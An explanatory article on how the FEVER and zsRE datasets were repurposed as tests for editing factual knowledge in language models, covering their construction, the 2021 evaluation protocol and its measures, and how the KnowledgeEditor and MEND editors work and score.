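# FEVER and zsRE as tests of editing factual knowledge in language models

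## Editing a trained model, and what FEVER and zsRE were built for

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and picks up facts along the way, such as which city is a country's capital or where a scientist studied. Model editing means changing a trained model's output on one chosen fact, and on whatever follows from it, without changing its other behaviour. From 2021, researchers mostly compared editing methods on two datasets that were built for other purposes in neighbouring fields. FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) consists of short claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions about relations between entities, such as the relation between a person and a university. Editing methods soon scored close to 100% on both. Whether these scores show that a method can correct a deployed model's mistakes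 depends partly on what the two datasets contain.

### Why correct a single fact

Some of the facts a trained model has learned are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) gives heads of state and country populations as examples of facts that go out of date. Its example of a plain error is a model that names "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. A good edit would make the model answer "Windhoek", even when the question is reworded, without changing its answers about other countries.

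A neural network stores what it has learned across its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. It has no entry for a fact that somebody could find and overwrite, as they could in a database, and nobody can simply read off which parameters hold the capital of Namibia. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) noted in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* that the usual training objective does not guarantee that a model learns any particular fact and offers no explicit way to update or remove one afterwards.

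One remedy is to correct the training data and train the model again. De Cao and colleagues consider this often unfeasible, because few groups can reproduce the training of a large model. Even a small correction, such as a new head of state, also requires the whole training run. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* that practitioners commonly retrain anyway, after adding corrected examples to the data. Others write a rule by hand that overrides the model on a known bad input. Such a rule is safe and takes little work, but it has no effect when a user words the question differently.

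That leaves fine-tuning, which here means continuing to train the model on the one corrected example until its output changes. This takes little computation. Its weakness is catastrophic forgetting, in which fixing one answer disturbs others because the same parameters serve many facts. De Cao and colleagues measured this with up to 100 training steps per correction. When they let fine-tuning adjust every layer of a question-answering model, the model gave the new answer every time, but only 67.55% of its predictions on other questions stayed the same. For a model that judged claims, the figure was 86.95%. When they adjusted only the first layer of the claim-judging model, 99.44% of its other predictions stayed the same, but it gave the new verdict on only 42.24% of reworded claims.

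The evidence against fine-tuning is uneven. On question answering, the first-layer version left 91.43% of other predictions unchanged, and the edit carried over to roughly nine in ten rewordings. Fine-tuning was also the baseline the team's own method had to beat. How much a changed prediction matters depends on the use. The team argues that people may already have analysed and tested a deployed model's outputs, so any unplanned change undoes some of that work.

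### BERT-base and BART-base

These experiments used two base models, meaning trained models that have not yet been edited. Both are Transformers, which are networks of stacked layers in which each word's representation depends on the words around it.

BERT-base, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. They trained it on books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). They picked 15% of the tokens (words or word fragments), hid most of these, and trained the network to recover the originals from the text on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence really followed another. A user can then turn BERT into a classifier by adding one small layer. Every input begins with a special marker, and the new layer takes as input the vector that the network computes at that position. In the version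 that De Cao and colleagues trained on FEVER, the layer outputs the probability that a claim is true. This classifier labeled 77.1% of claims correctly.

BERT predicts each missing word independently of the others, which makes it awkward for writing answers. *BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by combining an encoder with a decoder. The encoder reads the whole input in both directions, much as BERT does, and the decoder writes the output from left to right, basing each token on the input and the tokens already written. The network was pretrained to restore damaged documents. Replacing a stretch of text with a single blank was the most effective kind of damage, and it required the network to also predict how many words were missing.

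BART-base has six encoder layers, six decoder layers and 139 million parameters. De Cao and colleagues trained it further on zsRE, with the question as input and the answer as output. On their own split of the data, the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer for 22.1% of the questions.

Both models were small even then. The largest model that Roberts and colleagues tested in 2020 had about 11 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as BERT-base.

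### Closed-book prediction

The two models worked closed-book, so they received only the claim or the question. Roberts and colleagues introduced the term for question answering, by analogy with exams. In reading comprehension, the easiest form of the task, the model gets a passage that contains the answer. In open-domain question answering, it usually has to search a large collection for such a passage, like a student in an open-book exam. A closed-book model is like a student who had to memorise the material beforehand.

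This is hard, and model size matters a great deal. Roberts and colleagues raised the closed-book score on TriviaQA, a dataset of quiz questions, from 29.1 to 50.1 by increasing model size from 220 million to 11 billion parameters. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reports that BART had trouble retaining the details of what it had read and answering questions about the details it did retain. In *NanoKnow* (2026), closed-book accuracy also rose with size across the nanochat family of models. Every model improved sharply when given a passage containing the answer, but the relative gain was smaller for larger models.

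Editing almost requires the closed-book condition. If a system answers from retrieved text, the natural way to correct it is to correct the text. And if an edited model could consult a passage, a right answer might come from the passage rather than the edit. However, Thorne's team built FEVER, and Levy's team built zsRE, for systems with access to the text.

### FEVER: claims to check against Wikipedia

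Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built FEVER to advance automatic fact-checking. The datasets then in use held a few hundred claims, too few to train a system on. The team produced 185,445 claims in two stages with 50 annotators.

In the first stage, an annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims about the page's subject, each containing a single piece of information. Claims that only restated the sentence would have been trivial to verify, so annotators also saw the opening sentences of the linked pages and could use information from them. For instance, given a sentence listing India's neighbours, an annotator could write that India borders the world's most populous country.

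The annotators then altered their claims in six ways: rewording, negation, substitution of something similar, substitution of something dissimilar, making the claim more specific, and making it more general. For example, the guidelines change "Barack Obama toured the UK" to a negation saying that Obama had never been there, and to the substitution "Barack Obama visited France". An alteration may keep a claim true or make it false. Annotators had difficulty writing good negations. Most of them simply inserted "not" during the trials, and the team redesigned the interface to discourage this.

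In the second stage, annotators labeled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo without knowing which sentence it came from. For the first two labels, they also had to record the sentences that justified the verdict and set aside their own knowledge. The guidelines required caution. For example, the fact that Shakira is a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, since a person can hold two citizenships. About 17% of claims required combining several sentences, and about 12% required more than one page.

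When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team also checked 227 examples and found 91.2% correctly annotated. Most of the errors were in the evidence, and only four labels were wrong.

In scoring, a system earned credit for Supported or Refuted only if it also returned correct evidence. The team's own system searched Wikipedia for five pages, picked five sentences from them and compared these with the claim. Its accuracy was 31.87% under that rule and 50.91% when only the label counted. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes a public competition on the dataset, also identifies the search for evidence in a large body of text as what distinguished the task from earlier ones. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they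 did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. A FEVER label therefore describes how a claim relates to a particular body of text, which the closed-book classifier is not given when it outputs a probability that the claim is true.

### zsRE: questions that stand for relations

The purpose of zsRE was even further from editing. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) addressed relation extraction, the task of reading text and filling a knowledge base with facts such as *educated_at*(Turing, Princeton). Existing systems could extract only the types of relation for which they had training examples. Levy, Seo and colleagues instead expressed each relation as a question. A system that can answer "Where did Turing study?" from a sentence has extracted the fact, so a new relation requires only a new question rather than new training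 examples.

The zsRE team started from facts in Wikidata, a public knowledge base, that an earlier dataset had matched to Wikipedia articles. For each fact, they took the first sentence in the article that mentioned both the entity and the answer. Writing a question for every fact would have cost too much, so they had crowdworkers write question templates for each relation. Each worker saw four sentences in which an X replaced the entity and an underline marked the answer, and wrote a question about X that the underlined words answered in all four. For *educated_at*, the templates include "Where did x graduate from?", "In which university did x study?" and "What is x's alma mater?". Other workers tested each template on new sentences, and the team dropped those that failed too often.

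This left 1,192 templates for 120 relations and cost roughly $1,250. Inserting the entities into the templates gave more than 30 million examples, each with a question, a sentence and the answer or answers found in the sentence. The team added over two million negative examples, in which the sentence does not answer the question. In one, the question is who Angela Merkel is married to, and the sentence is about her political office.

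"Zero-shot" refers to the main experiment, which tested whether a system could extract a kind of fact for which it had no examples. The team divided the relations into 84 for training, 12 for development and 24 for testing, and repeated this with ten different divisions. When *educated_at* fell into the test set, no question about anybody's education appeared in training. Their system's F1 score, which combines the correctness of the answers given with the share of available answers found, was about 89 on new entities with familiar relations and about 40 on unseen relations. A new wording for a familiar relation lowered the score by only 3.5 points. The system answered by marking the first and last word of a span in the sentence, so it could not answer without the sentence.

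An example from each dataset shows what a closed-book model has to do without:

| | FEVER | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." | "What is Albert Einstein's alma mater?" |
| Text supplied or searched | One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County; another describes that county as the most populous in the country | A sentence from Wikipedia on Einstein's PhD from the University of Zürich |
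| Correct output | Supported, with the evidence sentences | University of Zürich |
| Input to a closed-book model | The claim alone | The question alone |

Neither the FEVER team nor the zsRE team mentions changing a trained model's answers as a use for its data. Mazzia and colleagues trace the problem of editing models to a 2020 paper by Sinitsin and colleagues, two years after FEVER and three years after zsRE.

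### KILT, the repackaging in between

In 2020, a year before the editing tests, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues published *KILT* (Knowledge Intensive Language Tasks). It converted eleven datasets to one format and linked them all to the same August 2019 copy of Wikipedia, so that researchers could compare systems across tasks. The conversion altered both FEVER and zsRE.

For FEVER, the team merged the original claims with the deliberately difficult ones added in a second edition, then removed every claim labelled NotEnoughInfo. Those claims come with no evidence, so the team could not check whether the label still held for the newer copy of Wikipedia. This reduced fact-checking to a choice between two labels, with 104,966 training claims. De Cao and colleagues trained BERT-base on this version.

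For zsRE, the team dropped the negative examples and merged all questions about the same entity and relation into one item. They made the input the entity's name followed by the relation's name, and moved the questions to a supplementary field. The three parts still shared no relations, with 84, 12 and 24 respectively, and the training set shrank to 147,909 items.

Later papers do not always distinguish between these versions. De Cao and colleagues give KILT's count as the size of the "original" zsRE. The survey by Mazzia and colleagues lists 120 million examples for zsRE and 420,000 for FEVER, which match neither the original papers nor KILT.

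KILT was still designed for systems that find their evidence, and its strictest scores counted answers only when the system had retrieved the right Wikipedia pages. For comparison, Petroni and colleagues also ran some models closed-book, including the larger version of BART, which has 406 million parameters. It labeled 78.93% of FEVER claims correctly without passages and 86.74% with three retrieved passages. On zsRE its accuracy was 9.14% without passages and 30.43% with them, and a system that learned retrieval and answering together reached 44.74%.

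## How the two datasets became editing tests

De Cao and colleagues turned the KILT versions of FEVER and zsRE into editing tests in 2021. To do this, they had to create new target answers for the base model, produce paraphrases of most inputs, and decide how to count side effects. Two other groups had published editing experiments in 2020, and much of the 2021 protocol addresses what those experiments had not measured.

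### Editing tests in 2020

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, worked mainly with images. They trained a network so that a few steps of gradient descent, the small parameter adjustments of ordinary training, could later change its output on a single input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they made 1,000 separate edits. For each, they took a test image and picked a class at random as the edit target, the output the edited model should give. They ran a similar test on ImageNet, a far larger image collection. In a German-English translation test, they sampled the edit targets from the model's own translations.

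On CIFAR-10 they reported how often an edit succeeded within ten steps, how many steps it needed, and its drawdown, which is the change in the network's error rate on the whole test set. They defined a local edit by how few predictions it changes on unrelated inputs, but drawdown doesn't measure that. If an edit makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, 100 predictions have changed but the drawdown is zero.

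Sinitsin and colleagues did not test reworded text. In their closest experiment, they edited a network on one photograph and then tested it on the most similar photograph they could find in the test set. One version of their network assigned the second photograph to the edited class 86.7% of the time. The experiment also used real mistakes, since the photographs came from a collection that a pretrained network classifies correctly less than 1% of the time, and the edit target was the correct class. The 2021 protocol contains no test restricted to real mistakes.

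Zhu, Rawat and colleagues edited facts in text in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020), and already used KILT's zsRE, along with T-REx, which matches facts to Wikipedia sentences. They changed a fact by swapping its answer for another answer to the same type of question. In their example, the Della Pia Glacier moves from Antarctica to Asia. They trained BERT on the altered questions, with 32 to 2,048 changed facts at once, and then scored it on reworded questions, so a change already had to carry over to the new wording to count.

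To check for side effects, they measured accuracy on the unchanged facts, which was enough to reveal severe damage. After training on T-REx, BERT-base answered 50.50% of the dataset's questions correctly. When the team changed 32 facts by fine-tuning the last layer without constraints, accuracy on the other facts fell to 1.12%. When they limited how far any parameter could move, it fell only to 43.40%. Even then, at least seven answers in a hundred went from right to wrong, and the score can't show how many changed in total. The model had answered about half of the questions wrongly from the start, and any number of those answers could have changed to other wrong answers without affecting accuracy.

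De Cao and colleagues raised this objection against both groups. Their protocol compares the edited model with the base model, because accuracy against correct answers cannot show whether a model still behaves as it did before the edit.

### The revision triple and its two companion sets

Each edit in the 2021 protocol uses a triple (x, y, a), where x is the edit input (a claim or a question), y is the base model's current answer to it, and a is the edit target. The editor, which is the method under test, takes the triple and produces new parameters θ′ from the base model's trained parameters θ, without changing the network's architecture. Every edit starts from the original θ, so edits do not accumulate.

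Each triple comes with two sets. O contains other inputs and the base model's answers to them, and P contains paraphrases of x. Ideally, O would include every other possible input, but in practice it is a finite sample from the dataset, so the team checks an edit to a FEVER claim only against other FEVER claims.

The stated aim is that a prediction should change only if the revised fact bears on it. O matches this aim only roughly, because every answer in it counts as one to preserve. A model that correctly inferred a consequence of its new fact would lose credit if O happened to include a question about that consequence. This will rarely happen when the sample consists of mostly unrelated inputs. Still, paraphrases are the only consequences of an edit for which the protocol gives credit.

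### The four measures

Let f(x; θ) be the answer that a model with parameters θ gives to the input x. For BERT, this is the more probable of the two verdicts. BART can generate any string of words, so its possible answers cannot all be listed and compared. The team instead used beam search, a decoding procedure that keeps several high-probability answers and ranks them, and took the top-ranked answer as the prediction.

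| Measure | Definition | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, or edit success | Share of triples for which f(x; θ′) = a | The edit target |
| Retain accuracy | Share of inputs x′ in O for which f(x′; θ′) = f(x′; θ) | The base model's own answer |
| Equivalence accuracy, or paraphrase accuracy | Share of paraphrases x̂ in P for which f(x̂; θ′) = a | The edit target |
| Performance deterioration | 1 − (accuracy with θ′ ÷ accuracy with θ) | The dataset's correct answers |

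Only performance deterioration depends on what is true according to the dataset. It measures the relative loss in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 76% is a deterioration of 5%.

Full fine-tuning on zsRE shows why the team wanted retain accuracy as well as performance deterioration. It changed about a third of the model's other answers, yet the deterioration was only 4.50%. Since BART-base answered only 22.1% of the questions correctly before the edit, this was a loss of about one percentage point. Most of the changed answers were wrong before the edit and presumably wrong after it, so accuracy alone would make the edit look almost harmless.

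Retain accuracy also misses changes in probability that leave the verdict the same. If the probability that a claim is true falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the verdict is still "true" and the prediction counts as retained. De Cao and colleagues wanted the probabilities to stay the same too, because other software may rely on them and would otherwise need recalibrating. They examined such shifts separately by plotting BERT's raw scores before and after editing.

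The measure also takes a lot of computation, since each edit produces a different model that has to be tested on all of O again. Editing each of FEVER's 10,444 validation claims in turn, and rechecking all the others each time, would take about 109 million predictions.

De Cao and colleagues did not merge the four measures into one score because, they argued, nobody can say exactly how much each one matters. Zhu and colleagues had averaged their two accuracies, which gives both the same weight. De Cao's team instead drew 1,000 random sets of weights and counted how often one method beat another. This makes the uncertainty more explicit, though it still puts failed edits and the loss of other facts on a single scale.

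The scores come from the validation data, which the team also used to choose among trained versions of the editor and to decide which layers to adjust in the fine-tuning baselines. Strictly, a final score should come from items not used to make such choices. With thousands of items and few choices, the distortion is probably small, but later work continued the practice.

### Preparing FEVER and zsRE

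FEVER needed less work, because KILT's two-label version gave every verdict exactly one alternative. This version has 104,966 training claims and 10,444 validation claims. Petroni and colleagues dropped another 3,675 validation claims, about a quarter, because they could not match the evidence closely enough to their newer copy of Wikipedia. De Cao and colleagues set each edit target to the opposite of the model's verdict, whether or not that verdict was correct.

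Levy and colleagues had split zsRE so that the training and evaluation data covered different relations, and KILT had kept that separation. De Cao and colleagues were not specifically interested in unfamiliar relations, so they split the data again, with the same mix of relations in the training and validation sets. They also counted each wording of a question as a separate item. This gave them 244,173 training items and 27,644 validation items, compared with KILT's 147,909 and 3,724.

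The team attributes its base model's higher score, compared with the larger BART's score on KILT's own split, to this overlap of relations. The new split also makes it harder to tell how well learned editors generalize. A learned editor is a second network that trains on many example edits and then outputs weight changes for the base model. If it is trained on thousands of questions about birthplaces and validated on more of them, a high score does not show that it could edit a kind of fact it was not trained on.

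De Cao and colleagues wanted plausible substitutes for the free-text answers in zsRE, which have no opposite to flip to. A question about a head of state, for example, should get another person as its new answer. They used beam search for this too. The top-ranked answer is the base model's prediction, and all the others on the list became possible edit targets. They acknowledge that this does not always yield an answer of the right type, although it usually should, because the model assigns these answers high probability. Zhu and colleagues could be more certain of the type because they drew each substitute from the recorded answers for the same relation. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), who reused De Cao and colleagues' data in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, write that people later filtered the zsRE targets by hand, but De Cao and colleagues do not mention this step.

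Both datasets were still short of paraphrases. FEVER has none, and in zsRE the crowdworkers' question templates supply a second wording for only about 30% of the data. Zhu and colleagues' counts are consistent with this. Of 147,905 facts, 47,156 had a spare question that they could set aside for testing.

The 2021 team generated paraphrases by back-translation. They used translation models to turn each claim or question from English into German and back, and collected 25 candidates for each. They then ran each candidate through the base model and dropped it if the model's answer differed from its answer to the original wording.

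This filter removes many garbled translations, since the model will often give a different answer to a sentence whose meaning has changed. It also removes good paraphrases that the base model happened to answer inconsistently. P therefore keeps only the wordings that the model already treated alike before the edit, and an edit may well carry over most easily to these.

The team used the paraphrases to score edits and, in some runs, to train the editor. The team never supplied paraphrases during an edit, because generating them would have slowed the procedure.

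### One claim and one question, step by step

Mitchell and colleagues print a sample item from each dataset. The FEVER sample is the claim "Nepal borders France", with "yes" as its edit target. It comes with the paraphrase "Nepal is bordered by France" and the unrelated claim "Belgium is made up of three regions." Under the 2021 protocol, and with invented probabilities, the item would go through these steps:

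1. BERT-base reads "Nepal borders France" and puts the probability that it is true at 0.08. Its verdict y is therefore "false", and flipping the label makes the edit target a "true".
2. Back-translation produces rewordings. "Nepal is bordered by France" enters P if BERT judges it false as well. If BERT judges it true, the team discards it.
3. BERT judges the claims in O. Suppose it puts the claim about Belgium at 0.90. "True" is now the verdict to preserve.
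4. The editor receives the claim, the old verdict and the target, and returns θ′.
5. The edited model reads everything again. The edit succeeds if "Nepal borders France" now scores above 0.5, and the paraphrase counts if it does too. The claim about Belgium counts as retained as long as it stays above 0.5.
6. To get the performance deterioration, the team compares the edited model's accuracy on FEVER's own labels with the base model's.

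Nepal does not border France, so a perfect score on this item means the edit replaced a correct verdict with a false one.

The zsRE sample is the question "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?", with "South America" as the edit target. Suppose BART's beam search lists "Antarctica", "South America" and "Africa", in that order. Then y is "Antarctica", and either of the other two could serve as the target a. The paraphrase "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?" stays in P only if BART also answers "Antarctica" to it. After the edit, BART should answer "South America" to both questions.

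The unrelated question in this sample asks which fictional work the character Dennis Rickman belongs to. The dataset's answer is *EastEnders*, a British soap opera. If the base model had answered *Coronation Street*, another soap opera, the edited model would have to give the same answer to keep its retain accuracy. A switch to *EastEnders* would count as damage under retain accuracy but as an improvement under performance deterioration. Such cases are common in zsRE because the base model answers nearly four in five questions wrongly, so a high retain accuracy there mostly means that the model has kept its old mistakes. The team intended this, since an edit about a mountain should not change answers about soap operas, even to correct them.

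### Why other researchers adopted the test

Convenience probably influenced the choice of datasets. KILT had just put both into one format, and De Cao had co-written KILT with James Thorne, the first author of the FEVER paper, among others. The experiments also took little compute. On four graphics cards, training the base models took about ten minutes for FEVER and three hours for zsRE, and training the editors took one day for FEVER and three days for zsRE.

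The two datasets also complement each other, because FEVER calls for a choice between two labels and zsRE for free text. De Cao and colleagues found that the side effects of editing differ between the two. A classifier's probabilities can change a lot without crossing 0.5, so its verdicts look stable. In a model that generates text, a slight change in the parameters can reorder the beam-search list and put a different answer on top. An editor that preserves verdicts on FEVER may therefore disturb answers on zsRE.

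The team says it preferred zsRE to better-known question sets such as SQuAD, Natural Questions and TriviaQA because zsRE has human-written paraphrases. These cover less than a third of the data, but they allow a check on the machine-made paraphrases.

Dataset size mattered because the editors were themselves trained networks. De Cao and colleagues trained editors with 54 million parameters for BERT and 67 million for BART, about half the size of the models they edited. Mitchell and colleagues trained theirs for up to 500,000 steps with ten examples per step. A few hundred hand-written corrections would hardly have been enough to train such networks. Flipped labels and beam-search answers meant that every claim or question could become a training edit without anybody writing a new answer.

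The 2021 team then released its code, data and trained models. Mitchell and colleagues reused the BERT-base and BART-base models, the training and validation split, and the machine-generated paraphrases to test their learned editor, MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition). This reuse made their results look directly comparable with the earlier ones. They also used the zsRE items to edit much larger models, with up to 11 billion parameters.

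The comparison is looser than it looks, because they changed the test in several ways. On FEVER, they drew each edit target at random instead of flipping the verdict. On average, half of these targets match the model's existing verdict, so an editor can succeed on them by changing nothing. They also averaged edit success over the original input and its paraphrases, which the 2021 protocol scored separately. Finally, they went back to measuring drawdown, the loss of accuracy, instead of retain accuracy, which De Cao and colleagues had faulted Sinitsin and colleagues for leaving out.

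Other groups then adopted the data. On the download page for ROME, a 2022 editing method, Bau Lab offers zsRE training and evaluation files that it describes as "consistent with MEND". In January 2024 the developers of EasyEdit, a software toolkit for model editing, announced KnowEdit, a benchmark they built by reorganising and cleaning existing datasets, including zsRE.

FEVER appears in neither collection. One likely reason is that editing research moved on to models that generate text. Questions with short answers suit these models, while a two-way classifier is an extra component. However, FEVER can easily be recast as text generation. *KGI* (2022), a system for the KILT tasks, was trained to write either "SUPPORTS" or "REFUTES".

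## How the first editors worked and what they scored

De Cao and colleagues designed their test to compare fine-tuning with their own learned editor, KnowledgeEditor. Mitchell and colleagues introduced another, MEND, later in 2021. Both editors start with the gradient that fine-tuning would use. For an edit, the loss is a number that is high when the model gives the edit target a low probability. The gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps that lower the loss. A learned editor uses a network to adjust the step so that it affects other answers less. KnowledgeEditor and MEND differ mainly in what their networks take as input.

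### KnowledgeEditor: from the text of an edit to a weight change

KnowledgeEditor works from the wording of the edit. It joins the edit input, the model's current answer and the edit target into one string and feeds this to a bidirectional LSTM, a small recurrent network that processes text word by word in both directions. A further layer condenses the result into a single vector. From that vector, five small networks for each weight matrix W compute the parts of the change:

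ΔW = σ(η) · (A ⊙ ∇L + B)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. A rescales the gradient, so the editor can amplify it for some weights and shrink or reverse it for others. B adds a change that does not depend on the gradient. The factor σ(η) lies between 0 and 1, and when it is close to 0, W barely changes. The edited matrix is W + ΔW.

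Predicting every entry of A and B separately would require an enormous editor, since a 768 × 768 matrix in BERT-base holds 589,824 weights. KnowledgeEditor instead predicts two vectors of 768 numbers for A and two more for B. It multiplies each pair into a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of one vector times the j-th number of the other. The result, called an outer product, has rank 1 because all its rows are multiples of a single row. Including the gate, the editor predicts only 3,073 numbers for the whole matrix, but it cannot choose the rescaling of each weight independently.

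When De Cao and colleagues left the gradient out of this design, the editor took about ten times as long to reach the same accuracy on FEVER, and on zsRE it never got past 75% success and 50% retain accuracy. Yet the full editor's updates barely resemble the gradient. Their average cosine similarity to it, a measure of shared direction that runs from −1 to 1, was about −0.02, compared with 0.45 for fine-tuning. The team suggests that the editor may have learned to turn the gradient towards directions that preserve other knowledge, or that the measure may be uninformative here because two directions in a space of a hundred million dimensions nearly always look unrelated.

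### Constraining predictions or constraining weights

Training has to teach the editor to leave other answers alone. De Cao and colleagues framed this as a constrained problem: make the loss on the edit as low as possible, provided that predictions on other inputs move by no more than a margin m. They measured the movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For an unrelated input x′ it is

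Σ p(c | x′; θ) · log [ p(c | x′; θ) / p(c | x′; θ′) ],

summed over the possible answers c, where θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after the edit. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed at all.

Unlike retain accuracy, KL divergence measures changes in the model's probabilities even when its verdict stays the same. It is about 0.41 when BERT's probability for a claim falls from 0.95 to 0.55, and about 0.001 when it falls from 0.95 to 0.94. For FEVER, the team started with a margin of 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of its edits, down to a floor of 0.001. Starting with a tight margin might have prevented the editor from learning any edits.

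Checking all other inputs at every training step would take too long, so the team estimated the divergence from random samples. For BART, they computed it only over the answers that beam search returned. They enforced the margin by adding a penalty to the loss, whose weight changes during training depending on whether the editor exceeds the margin.

An alternative is to limit how far the weights move, as Zhu and colleagues had done in 2020. They would have preferred to cap the increase in loss on the unmodified facts, but thought enforcing that would take too much computation. They reasoned that the loss changes continuously with the weights, so a small change in the weights should change the loss only slightly. This is correct for small enough changes, but it doesn't establish how small they must be, and that depends on which weights change.

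When De Cao and colleagues trained KnowledgeEditor with a limit on weight distance instead of the KL constraint, 99.10% of edits succeeded on FEVER, but retain accuracy was 45.10%. With only two possible verdicts, a model guessing at random would agree with the old one about half the time. The measured performance deterioration of 35.29% implies that accuracy on FEVER dropped from 77.1% to about 50%, which is no better than chance. On zsRE, retain accuracy was 46.66%.

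Limiting weight distance can still help. In the same experiments, the method of Zhu and colleagues, which applies such a limit directly to fine-tuning, raised retain accuracy for all-layer fine-tuning from 86.95% to 94.07% on FEVER and from 67.55% to 95.56% on zsRE, though only about 81% of edits succeeded on zsRE. A distance limit can restrain fine-tuning, which follows the gradient, but when used to train an editor it treats harmless and harmful changes of the same length alike. The KL constraint comes closer to what Zhu's team originally wanted, and a learned editor makes it practical because the heavy computation happens during training rather than at each edit.

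### MEND: rewriting the two factors of the gradient

MEND's network takes the gradient of an edit as input, not its text. The gradient's size makes this difficult. A 10,000 × 10,000 weight matrix has a gradient of 100 million numbers. Mitchell and colleagues calculate that even a linear map from the gradient of a d × d matrix to a rank-1 update would need 2d³ parameters, or two trillion for a matrix of this size.

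They avoid this with a known property of the gradient. For a single token, a layer takes a vector u and computes z = Wu, and the rest of the network turns z into a loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to z is a vector δ. The weight in row i and column j of W affects only the i-th entry of z, and a small change in that weight changes the entry by u_j times as much. The derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is therefore δ_i × u_j, so the full gradient is the outer product δuᵀ.

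For example, if u = (2, 1, 0) and δ = (0.5, −1), the gradient has the rows (1, 0.5, 0) and (−2, −1, 0), and the second row is −2 times the first. The vectors u and δ are enough to reconstruct the whole matrix. For the 10,000 × 10,000 layer, they contain 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. *PropMEND* (2025), which describes a later editor in the same line, states that the computation for a d × m matrix grows with d + m rather than d × m, and that the editor loses no information. An edit usually involves several tokens. Each token contributes its own pair of vectors, and the gradient for the whole edit is the sum of the outer products of these pairs.

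For each token, MEND's network takes u and δ side by side, after normalising them because their sizes can differ by orders of magnitude. It outputs two new vectors of the same lengths, ũ and δ̃. The edited matrix is then

W′ = W − α · Σ δ̃ũᵀ,

where the sum runs over the tokens and α is a learned step size for the layer. The network has a single hidden layer. At the start of training it returns its input unchanged, so learning begins from something like an ordinary gradient step. Weight matrices of the same shape share one network, with small adjustments for each layer.

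During training, MEND makes an edit using one wording of a question, then computes the loss on another wording and adds the KL divergence on a randomly chosen unrelated input. The two terms have fixed weights, so the KL term is a penalty rather than a constraint with a margin. De Cao's team had criticised Sinitsin and colleagues for the same choice, arguing that a penalty discourages side effects without bounding them. MEND's measured side effects on the two datasets were nevertheless small.

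Later editors still use this decomposition. *HiEdit* (2026) describes current learned editors as networks that take the same two vectors as input and transform fine-tuning gradients into parameter updates.

### Scores on BERT-base and BART-base

The table gives percentages for single edits. In the lower three rows, success also includes paraphrases, and retain accuracy is missing because Mitchell and colleagues measured drawdown instead.

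| Tested by | Editor | FEVER success | FEVER retain accuracy | zsRE success | zsRE retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Cao and colleagues | Fine-tuning, all layers | 100 | 86.95 | 100 | 67.55 |
| De Cao and colleagues | Fine-tuning, first layer | 100 | 99.44 | 98.68 | 91.43 |
| De Cao and colleagues | KnowledgeEditor | 98.80 | 98.14 | 94.65 | 98.73 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 76 | – | 96 | – |
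| Mitchell and colleagues | KnowledgeEditor | 95 | – | 98 | – |
| Mitchell and colleagues | MEND | above 99 | – | 98 | – |

Fine-tuning succeeded almost every time partly because it kept taking steps until the output changed or it reached 100 steps. De Cao and colleagues report that one step was usually enough. KnowledgeEditor makes only one update, whether or not it works. When the team let it repeat the update under the same stopping rule, its success rate rose to 100% on FEVER and 99.23% on zsRE.

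KnowledgeEditor's advantage was therefore in the other measures, and it differed between the datasets. On FEVER, first-layer fine-tuning retained slightly more of the other predictions, but its edits carried over to only 42.24% of paraphrases, compared with 82.69% for KnowledgeEditor. Training KnowledgeEditor on paraphrases as well raised its figure to 95.25%. On zsRE, KnowledgeEditor did a little worse than first-layer fine-tuning on machine-made paraphrases (86.50% against 89.86%) but retained seven percentage points more of the other answers.

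Fine-tuning's low FEVER score in the lower half, 76%, is consistent with this, because an editor that always changes the original claim but misses many rewordings scores lower when success includes the rewordings.

Scores this close to 100% make it hard to tell good editors from mediocre ones. Mitchell and colleagues provide evidence that the tests are easy in this sense. When they removed the normalisation of MEND's inputs, success fell from 86% to 2% on a third task, in which a small language model had to continue Wikipedia passages in a prescribed way, but only from above 99% to 97% on the short questions of zsRE.

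The other piece of evidence is a cache that changes no weights. It stores the edit target along with the average of the model's final internal vectors for the edit input. If a later input has an average close enough to the stored one, the cache returns the edit target. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. With a suitable distance threshold, the cache scored 96% on FEVER and above 99% on zsRE, but only 0.1% on the Wikipedia passages. Its drawdown on FEVER and zsRE was about the same as MEND's.

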